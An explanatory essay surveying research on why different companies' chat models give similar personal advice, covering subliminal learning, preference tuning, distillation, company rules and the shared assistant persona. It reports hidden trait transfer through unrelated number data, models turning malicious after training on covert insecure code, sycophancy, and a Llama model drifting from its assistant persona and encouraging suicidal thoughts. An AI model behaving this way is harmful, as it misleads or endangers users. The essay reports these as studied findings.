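The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which relies on both models starting from the same weights. A simplified version shows why that matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference for owls, and let J be a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output on number prompts then differs from the original model's by about Jd. If the student starts from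 the same original weights and takes one small training step to reduce its squared error on that output, its weights change by

s = η JᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The student's change overlaps with the teacher's by

d · s = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. So whatever the prompts are about, the student moves partly in the direction that made the teacher prefer owls, or at worst not at all along it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the same change d could mean something else entirely in its network, so nothing guarantees the overlap.

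Later experiments show that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues trained small base models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. They counted a run as transfer if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that showed transfer | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
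|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Related models may respond to a trait in similar ways internally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted internal directions for ten traits from two chat versions of Olmo 3. A direction from either version helped predict the number sequences that the other wrote when it had the trait. Directions from one model family did not help predict the sequences written by another.

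Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. One student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers with the hidden instructions used in training, but in 13% without them, not far above its original 9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA.

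Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that training all the weights can transfer a preference too, but needs far more data. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Large companies have far more data than that. But a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and it is uncertain whether a habit like reassuring people could pass through numbers at all.

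Preferences more plausibly pass between different companies' models through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model that liked, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Students from other model families still acquired the liking. On closer inspection, people and models could often find traces of it in the remaining text. When a company trains a model on another model's advice, the student can imitate the comfort and recommendations directly, without needing such traces.

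### Which models should agree most

If shared human writing causes the agreement, a model's advice should depend less on which company made it than on the text it was trained on. Models trained on similar web pages in the same languages should agree about equally, and their base models should already favor the same advice. Models should agree most on dilemmas where the people who wrote the text agreed.

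If models learned their advice from other models, a model trained on another's outputs should agree with it more than with other models trained on similar web text. Two models trained on the same model's outputs should also agree with each other. These related models should share unusual phrases and unpopular verdicts as well as common ones. Agreement between different companies' models should have grown as text written by chat models spread. Traits passed on through seemingly unrelated data should matter mostly among models built from the same base.

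Existing comparisons give little evidence that training one model on another's output strongly affects its verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's newer models agreed about as weakly on Reddit quarrels as their earlier ones, although the newer models judged harder posts. In the same study, DeepSeek's assignments of blame were much closer to GPT-4.1's than to Gemini's, as expected if it had learned from OpenAI's models. But in van Nuenen's study of relationship advice, DeepSeek's leave ratio was closer to Gemini's than to GPT-4.1-nano's. In Borah and colleagues' study, Qwen usually put custom before personal preference and GPT-5.4-mini did not, even though Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material. None of these comparisons pairs a model with the one that actually wrote its training material, so they could easily miss a real resemblance.

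Models from the same company sometimes seem especially similar. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study of financial advice, the advice from the two OpenAI models implied almost the same degree of patience, while Gemini's implied slightly more. The two OpenAI models may well share training text or derive from the same earlier model, but OpenAI also chose the raters and wrote the rules for both, which could explain the similarity too.

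## Could preference tuning and company rules explain the agreement?

Preference tuning can turn a mild taste among raters into something a model does nearly every time. If raters at different companies share that taste, their models will develop the same habit. Chat models reassure people more after post-training than before it. But when Kumar and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through its training, they found that much of this change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate replies from other companies' models. Preference tuning and written company rules are also better at explaining why models respond in a similar manner than why they reach the same verdicts.

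### How a small preference becomes a habit

Developers first turn raters' choices into a reward, r(y), a number that is higher for replies y that raters like better. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer reply a to reply b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If raters choose a comforting reply over a challenging one in 60% of comparisons, the comforting reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

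Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gave to reply y before preference tuning, and π(y) the probability it gives afterwards. The standard objective is to find the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the model would do best by always giving the reply with the highest reward.

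Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum lies where r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A reply's new probability is therefore its old one times the exponential of its reward over β, rescaled. DPO aims for the same solution without first estimating a separate reward.

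Suppose a model comforts and challenges equally often before tuning. With β at 1, the reward gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of comforting by 1.5, so the model comforts in 60% of its replies, which is as often as the raters prefer it. With β at 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds by about 58, and the model comforts in 98% of its replies. Pretraining penalises a model for departing from a 60 to 40 split in its training text, but preference tuning with a low β rewards it for giving the more popular kind of reply far more often than the raters choose it.

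Developers usually stop training before the model reaches this solution, and their estimates of the reward contain errors, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

### When raters favour familiar text

Raters could make advice more uniform even if they had no opinion about which option a reply should recommend. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people favour text that feels familiar, and that this preference alone makes a tuned model's replies less varied. It cites psychological research showing that people come to like things they encounter often, and tend to judge easily read statements as truer and better.

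Leaving out a term that depends only on the question and cancels, they write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y),

where u(y) is how useful the reply really is and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. The starting model's own probability stands in for familiarity, because a model gives high probability to text that resembles much of what it has read. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

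π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(u(y)/β).

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all and cancels. Tuning then raises their pre-tuning probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters prefer familiar text even slightly.

Suppose three kinds of advice about the job offer are equally good, and γ is 3:

| Advice | Probability before | Cubed | Probability after |
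|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to your mother before deciding | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Ask the employer for a later start | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Take the job and pay for care | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Two models that started with these probabilities would give the same advice 38% of the time before tuning and 64% of the time after it, even though no rater had compared the merits of the three suggestions.

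The effect depends on both models starting with the same most likely answer. If the second model had started with the probabilities in reverse order, the two would have agreed in 29% of cases before tuning and 11% after it. A preference for familiar text would still make each model more consistent with itself, which may explain how GPT-4 and Claude Haiku could each be so consistent on Reddit quarrels and still agree so weakly with each other.

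Zhang and colleagues tested for this taste using HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with the same correctness rating. In these pairs, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the reply that had a higher probability under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another's.

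These estimates do not give γ directly, because the researchers measured the average probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole reply. Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity. If familiar wording is often clearer, part of α reflects a real difference in usefulness.

Tuning does not remove all of a model's variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked a tuned model for several poems with a probability for each, it kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% when they asked for a single poem. Someone with a dilemma could likewise ask for five different recommendations, though the researchers did not test personal advice.

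### Why separate companies' raters could push the same way

Companies hire different raters, but people in general share the psychological tendencies that Zhang and colleagues describe. Similar web text would make the same sort of reply familiar to all the raters. Collecting more ratings would not remove these effects, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference data increases. Raters everywhere also judge advice before anyone has acted on it, and people tend to prefer replies that affirm them.

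Models that act as raters may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer longer answers and text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The study itself found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If that preference comes mostly from pretraining, two companies that pretrain their own judges on similar text could end up rewarding similar replies.

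Raters may also agree because some replies are better. A reply that asks the person what their mother wants is more useful than one that ignores her, and raters at every company should notice this. In the formula, this is a difference in u(y), and it can make models agree even if they initially tended to give different replies. Companies publish few of their ratings, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the raters' shared preference is for familiar text and how much is for good advice.

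### Where in training the manner appears

If preference tuning causes the reassuring manner, it should appear when preference tuning begins. Kumar and colleagues took 1,652 requests for advice from Reddit, Stack Exchange, a counselling site and a careers site, and gave them to four released versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model. The same three judges as before sorted the replies into the five advisory approaches.

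| Share of Healer replies | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| After SFT | 70.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% |
| After preference tuning | 78.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Human advice | 42.3% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

SFT and preference tuning both contributed, but which contributed more depends on which model judges the replies. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, SFT accounts for a rise of 43 percentage points and preference tuning for 8. SFT also accounts for more of the rise with Gemma as the judge (23 points against 16), but preference tuning accounts for slightly more with Qwen (22 against 19).

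The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a training method. Kumar and colleagues used a question-and-answer template for the base model and a chat format for the other versions, so some of the first jump may come from the format. The released versions also differ in both training data and training method.

Advice became less varied according to only one of the three judges' sets of scores. The effective number of approaches fell from 3.73 in the base model to 2.33 in the final one when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge. It rose slightly with the other two judges, from 2.48 to 3.01 and from 2.72 to 3.05.

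Much of the change was in the quality of the comfort. Healer and Enabler, which cover all the soothing replies and some neutral ones, already made up 68% to 77% of the base model's replies, depending on the judge, and 81% to 89% of the final model's. During training, Enabler replies became much rarer and Healer replies more common, so the model learned to connect its advice to the person's own situation and choices more than it learned to be gentle.

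Olmo's base model, answering in a question-and-answer format, also gave few challenging replies. Stoic and Doomer, the two categories for such replies, made up about 8% to 10.5% of the base model's replies and 2% to 4% of the final model's, compared with 38% to 42% of human replies. Post-training removed most of the model's challenging replies, but most of the gap between Olmo and human advisers existed before then. This may be partly because the base model had trained on a good deal of text from chat models.

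A preference for familiar text cannot explain this pattern by itself. Enabler was the base model's most common approach by every judge's scores, so raising the probabilities to a higher power should have made it even more common. With GPT-5.4-nano's shares and an exponent of 3, this would give 69% Enabler and 20% Healer. The real model instead shifted from Enabler towards Healer, so something in its post-training must have favoured Healer replies for their content. This calculation is rough because the shares are averages over many situations, while the formula applies to each situation separately.

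Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task might make the manner more uniform. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across all the tasks. A sympathetic, orderly reply could be such a strategy, since it is acceptable in nearly any conversation, but they make no prediction about advice specifically. Olmo's final training stage mixed general chat with mathematics and code, and the Healer share fell by 4 to 6 points.

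### Who wrote the examples and chose the winners

The SFT stage in the table combines two stages. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers first trained a reasoning version of the model on about 2.3 million examples. For ordinary chat, they took requests from real users and had DeepSeek R1 write the replies. They then trained this reasoning model on another 2.2 million examples to produce the chat model. About 14% of the requests in this second set came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the developers replaced older replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

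The rise in Healer replies after SFT is therefore partly a result of distillation. Olmo learned how to talk to people largely from models that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already tuned. Those companies' raters may have shaped Olmo's manner indirectly, through the replies it imitated.

Few people took part in the preference stage either. For many pairs, the developers had a large Qwen model write the preferred reply and a very small one write the rejected reply, without anyone comparing the two. For others, a GPT model judged replies from several models, and the developers used the reply it judged worst as the rejected one.

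Pairs of this kind can strengthen a style of reply that nobody asked for. If the large model comforts in 90% of its replies and the small one in 80%, their odds of comforting are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. With β at 1, fully fitting the preference model to such pairs would multiply the tuned model's odds by 9/4. A model that comforted in 70% of its replies before tuning would then do so in 84%, only because the large model happened to comfort more than the small one.

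The developers did rely partly on their own taste when choosing which version to release. They talked to the candidates, in what they call "vibe tests", and considered their impressions along with test scores. The effect of these choices on personal advice is unknown.

### Other evidence on which stage narrows replies

Research on other kinds of writing also suggests that both stages play a role. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tülu 3, another openly released model. On a scale where 100% is the most varied, the base model scored 45.4%, falling to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, so in their results SFT played as large a role as the preference tuning they emphasise.

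Other studies disagree about whether SFT makes answers less varied. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that SFT preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After tuning, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in Liu's truthfulness test all had the same meaning. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research from 2026 that found SFT to be a major source of the loss of variety. The conflict may come from the training examples, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can make replies either more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

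A small part of the training data can give a model a recognisable habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand model-written replies about relationships might shape a model's advice in the same way, and other developers who trained on the same public dataset would pass the habit to their own models.

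Post-training can also make a model choose one option almost every time, even when it has no reason to prefer any. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked models to pick among options that should have come up equally often, and more than 94% of the calls gave the same option. For some questions, the favourite's log-odds advantage was above 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve an advantage of 14 to 7, which still means odds of about 1,100 to one.

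A similar collapse on personal dilemmas would make a model almost always give the same advice, even where it rated both options as equally good. Collapse alone would not explain why models from different companies favour the same option.

### Training on human advice instead

If model-written examples produce the uniform manner, training on human replies should reduce it. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained the final Olmo model on human advice about 6,610 situations. One version was trained to write only the human reply, another to write a short plan before the reply, and a third to begin with a reconstruction of the reasoning behind the reply.

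The effective number of approaches, based on GPT-5.4-nano's scores, rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human advice. Similar training widened the range of approaches used by a Llama and a Qwen model. These results are stronger evidence for the role of examples than the comparison of released versions, because the models started from the same weights and changed when the researchers gave them different replies to imitate.

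The imitation models became more varied without becoming much better at choosing an approach. When the human adviser had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitation models' replies were Doomer replies, which challenge without offering a way forward. When the human adviser had given a Healer reply, 27% to 31% of the imitation models' replies were Enabler replies, compared with 12.5% of the original model's.

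The researchers then asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies without knowing which model had written them. They ranked each imitation model above the original in only 23% to 25% of rankings when considering what the person would want now, and in 25% to 26% when considering what would help in the longer term. They also rated the imitations as less truthful and more harmful.

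Ratings like these would push any company's model back towards the original manner. If raters prefer the original in 76% of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.76 / 0.24), or about 1.15. With β at 0.5, that gap multiplies the odds of the original manner by 10, so a model that used both manners equally before tuning would then use the original one 91% of the time.

The raters may have disliked the wording, content or harshness of the human-style replies, and the study does not show which of these mattered. It did show that raters do not always dislike a more varied manner. Kumar and colleagues had the original model write several new replies to each situation, some guided by the human reply, and trained it on the one closest in approach to the human's. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its advice.

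The resulting model made challenge a central part of its reply in 51% of the situations where a judge thought challenge was warranted, compared with 28.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning for quality alone. A second group of 159 raters ranked the new model above the original 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% of the time for longer-term help, though they also rated it slightly more harmful. A model therefore doesn't have to reassure nearly everyone to suit raters, and developers could keep more challenge by training for it directly.

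### Do tuning and examples change verdicts too?

A model's manner and opinions can change at different stages of training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tested them throughout on 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classed each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the questions are political, so the results bear only indirectly on personal dilemmas.

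SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, made the model more supportive instead, by 15 points. These shifts matched the examples related to the test topics, in which 72% of the WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca replies were supportive.

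Preference tuning on two widely used public datasets usually changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets seldom took different positions and differed mainly in length, tone and style. But support on climate change rose by 20 points with one tuning method and 27 with another.

The researchers also made their own pairs of replies, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the share of supportive answers by 53 points when the model already leaned toward support, but when the training went against the model's lean, its answers shifted only part of the way. The formula for the tuned model predicts this kind of resistance. A reward gap that raises a reply's probability from 50% to 98% would raise one that started at 1% to only about 37%.

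The contents of preference data may explain why chat models are more alike in how they give advice than in what they recommend. Two replies about the job offer might both leave the decision open, while one is warmer and better organised. Training on many such pairs would teach every company's model to be warm and organised, but would mostly preserve whatever lean towards "leave" or "stay" the model had after SFT. Nobody has yet counted how often paired replies in companies' own preference data recommend different options.

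*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, provides the clearest evidence that post-training can change verdicts. In the first of its four studies, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set a person's own interests against those of a group, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the other dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did.

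A second study found that most of the models, but not GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no" whether that meant acting or not. If someone asks "Should I take the job?", the biases towards inaction and towards "no" both favour staying near the mother. If they ask "Should I turn the job down?", the bias towards "no" favours leaving, while the bias towards inaction probably still favours staying. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole", such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends.

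The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. Further training does not automatically create the biases, so the content of the chat training probably matters. Maier attributed the biases to training based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

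A bias towards inaction could make different companies' models lean towards the same option in dilemmas where one option keeps things as they are. This fits van Nuenen's finding that models wrote much less about leaving a partner than Reddit commenters did. But the comparison with a base model covers only one model family and doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from those of preference tuning. Post-training can also make the verdicts of different companies' models differ more, as it did in Borah and colleagues' dilemmas about custom and personal preference.

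### What companies tell their models about advice

Companies also write rules for the behaviour they want. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. It also warns against flattery, moralising and paternalism. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help people pursue their own goals without steering them, to avoid flattering them or always agreeing with them, and to support their ties with other people.

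In its instructions for Claude, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement, while OpenAI sets out more separate rules, ranks them by authority and illustrates many of them with sample replies. On personal advice, though, the two sets of instructions would lead to much the same conversation. Neither company tells its model whether a career should come before a parent, and a model that followed either set would take the person's worry about their mother seriously, mention that she may be managing less well than she says, and leave the decision to them.

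Another reason Anthropic gives for restraint is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. This is close to the worry that everyone will end up consulting the same adviser. A model that withholds its verdict for this reason will influence people's choices less, but its replies may also look more like those of other cautious models.

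Such rules could help explain why models cite autonomy much more often than people do when judging a dilemma. They explain flattery less well, since both companies forbid it. Klem and Peters still found sycophantic results in most of their tests of both companies' apps, though those tests also count sympathy and indirect suggestions, which the rules allow. When models share a habit their makers have tried to prevent, users' and raters' tastes are a more likely cause than the rules.

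A company's rules can influence models made by other developers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow the company's instructions, and Olmo's developers then trained Olmo on replies from GPT-4.1. Two models could therefore behave as if they had the same rules even if only one developer had written any.

### Training a character

Some developers use written principles to train a model to have a character, with consistent traits that should show in every conversation. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues did this with three openly available models and 11 characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. The trained models were harder to talk out of their characters than models that had only been instructed to adopt them. The training hardly changed the models' general abilities.

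The same model can become caring or malevolent, so shared pretraining text does not determine how an adviser will treat people. Companies that use this method choose the character, and there is little commercial demand for a malevolent one. They could still choose characters that give different advice. A humorous adviser and a deeply caring one might both be pleasant to talk to, but they would probably handle a question about an ailing mother quite differently.

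Anthropic has also used advice as training material. According to Kumar and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes training on conversations about difficult situations in which the model explains its ethical choices to the user. The training also included stories, as well as documents about the constitution, and aimed to shape the model's judgement, not only to reward the right behaviour. Such training could make one company's models give similar reasons across many dilemmas, including ones the examples did not cover.

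Preference tuning and company rules would make different companies' models agree only if the companies taught similar reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be honest, considerate advisers that leave decisions to the user. Training towards that character could make their models treat users in similar ways, even if the companies used different raters and examples. The models could still disagree about whether a user should take a particular job.

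## Could a shared assistant character or shared internal structure explain it?

Competing companies may have trained their models to play similar characters. Base models can imitate many kinds of people, and if every company's post-training favours a helpful professional, their models will treat someone with a dilemma in a similar way. Measurements inside three chat models support this, but they provide little evidence about which option such a character would recommend. Models may also have similar internal representations of situations, whatever character their makers choose. The evidence for this is weaker than it seemed in 2024, and models with very similar representations can still give different answers.

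### One character among many

To predict text well, a base model has to predict what many different people would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a Claude base model continuing a story in which a woman wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know that he wants it too. In the model's continuation, the man writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance of getting the job, which fits what each character wants and knows.

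Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call such characters personas. They propose that a model learns to imitate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When someone sends a message, the chat model predicts how this character would reply. They named the idea and collected the evidence for it, though other writers had suggested it before.

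On this view, each example in post-training is evidence about who is replying. Let P(c) be the probability that a base model in effect gives to character c as the writer of a reply. After training on replies y₁ to yₙ to messages x₁ to xₙ, that probability becomes

P(c | replies) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, c).

Suppose the character answering the message about the job and the mother is either a counsellor, with a probability of 5%, or a blunt forum commenter, with a probability of 95%. If the counsellor is four times as likely as the commenter to write each example reply, each example multiplies the counsellor's odds by four. After five examples, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1,024 to 19, a probability of about 98%.

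Two companies could therefore use completely different examples and end up with the same character, if both sets sound like a counsellor. The character would also have habits that none of the examples showed. If counsellors in the pretraining text rarely tell a client which job to take, the model would rarely do so either, even if no rater or company rule had dealt with it. Marks and colleagues think post-training is not purely this kind of updating, so the formula is only a rough guide.

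The best evidence for the idea is that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests also began to say they wanted to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. This difference makes sense if training changes which character the model imitates, because supplying insecure code suggests malice when it is done secretly but not when the user asked for it.

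Other behaviour is harder to explain by the assistant character. In one test, the text described a user tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the opposite result 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability in such tests. The chat model was completing the user's words, so its preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the character explains.

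Pretraining text about earlier chatbots may make the characters of newer assistants more alike. An assistant learns in post-training that it is an AI system, and the most relevant examples in its pretraining text are increasingly conversations with ChatGPT and its competitors. Marks and colleagues report that such text appears to influence the characters of current assistants. A company's assistant could therefore resemble earlier ones even if the company did not deliberately copy their replies.

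### Finding the assistant inside three models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three chat models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and oracle, with five sets of instructions for each role. Under each set, every model answered the same 240 questions, such as what the character thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Each model therefore gave 1,200 replies per role.

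Another model identified the replies that played the role convincingly. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get a direction for the role. Some roles produced two directions, one from replies in which the model still called itself an AI and one from replies in which it did not. They also averaged the activations over replies in which the model answered as itself.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as analyst, reviewer and consultant. The model's default character lay only 3% of the full range from the professional end. Along each of the next nine directions, it lay nearer the middle.

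Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role lined up with the main direction in each model, and the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but different in Gemma. The third matched only moderately between Qwen and Llama (0.56), and Gemma's hardly matched either.

The 0.92 is easy to misread. It shows that the three models separate consultants from ghosts in nearly the same way, but not that their default characters are 92% alike. When the researchers compared each default character with the individual roles and with a similar set of traits, they found some differences:

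| Model | Roles closest to the default | Traits closest to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist | calm, methodical, conscientious |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator | pensive, educational, meticulous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, teacher | strategic, patient, diplomatic |

All three sound like sensible professionals, but Llama's is warmer and more tactful than Gemma's.

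The Assistant Axis is the default character's average activations minus the average over the roles. To find out whether it exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama to the activations of base models from the same families. They then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often someone with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

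Base models therefore already associate something like the assistant with human helpers. This fits the view that post-training selects an existing kind of character, and suggests why separate companies might select similar ones. But the axis came from chat models, so the experiment does not show that a base model would answer a dilemma as a therapist without steering.

### What the character would mean for the job offer

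Counsellors and consultants usually help people think a decision through without making it for them. If every company's model imitates such a professional, that shared character could explain why the models are reassuring and often appeal to autonomy. It could also help explain why Olmo's base model, answering in a question-and-answer format, already soothed people far more often than it challenged them.

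The character explains much less about the verdict. Good counsellors disagree about whether someone should move away from an ailing parent, and being patient or methodical doesn't favour either option. Professional caution might make every model less likely to recommend a drastic step such as leaving a partner, but when someone must either lose a career opportunity or leave a mother who is getting weaker, it is unclear which option is the drastic one.

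A shared character may also be less stable in the conversations where people most need advice. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the user. The chat models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Disclosures of emotional distress were among the messages that moved models furthest.

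In one simulated conversation, Llama's activations moved away from the assistant end of the axis as the user's distress continued, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Preventing the activations from falling below a set point on the axis reduced this behaviour. In separate tests with prompts designed to elicit harmful characters, the same method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

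When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant end, they took on different characters. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma tended to take on non-human characters, and Llama did both. Most studies of agreement send each model one self-contained message. If someone spent an hour describing their fear of losing their mother, the models might become less alike, and studies of single messages would overstate their similarity. Nobody has yet compared different models' advice over such conversations.

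### Do models represent situations alike?

A model's representation of a text is the set of activations that the text produces in the model. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. If the hypothesis is right, two companies' models might represent the job offer in nearly the same way, even if they were trained very differently.

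Researchers cannot compare two models' activations number by number, because each model has its own list length and its own arrangement. They compare relations between texts instead. For a set of n texts, they subtract each model's average activations and then multiply the lists for texts i and j together, number by number, and add up the results. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other, with an entry for every pair of texts. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

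CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

This score is 1 when the tables have the same proportions. Another score measures how many nearest neighbours two models share. If four of the ten texts most similar to the job-offer message are the same in both models, the overlap for that message is 0.4.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on CKA for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The score rises with the ratio of activations per text to the number of texts. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, with d numbers for each of n texts, the score is about d / (n + d), which is 0.8 for 1,024 texts and 4,096 numbers per text. Real activations vary less evenly than random numbers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows as models get wider.

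The problem grows with the number of layers, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 chances of a high score, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's texts so that they no longer matched the other's, and recalculated the score each time. They set the new zero at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.7, a raw score of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.33.

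They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. After it, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched image models more closely on which items are most alike, but not on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

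The MIT researchers responded constructively, according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an account from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the original problem as being that the hypothesis concerns agreement about the whole structure, while its support came from overlap between neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that without a stronger test of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake chance correlations for a shared picture of reality.

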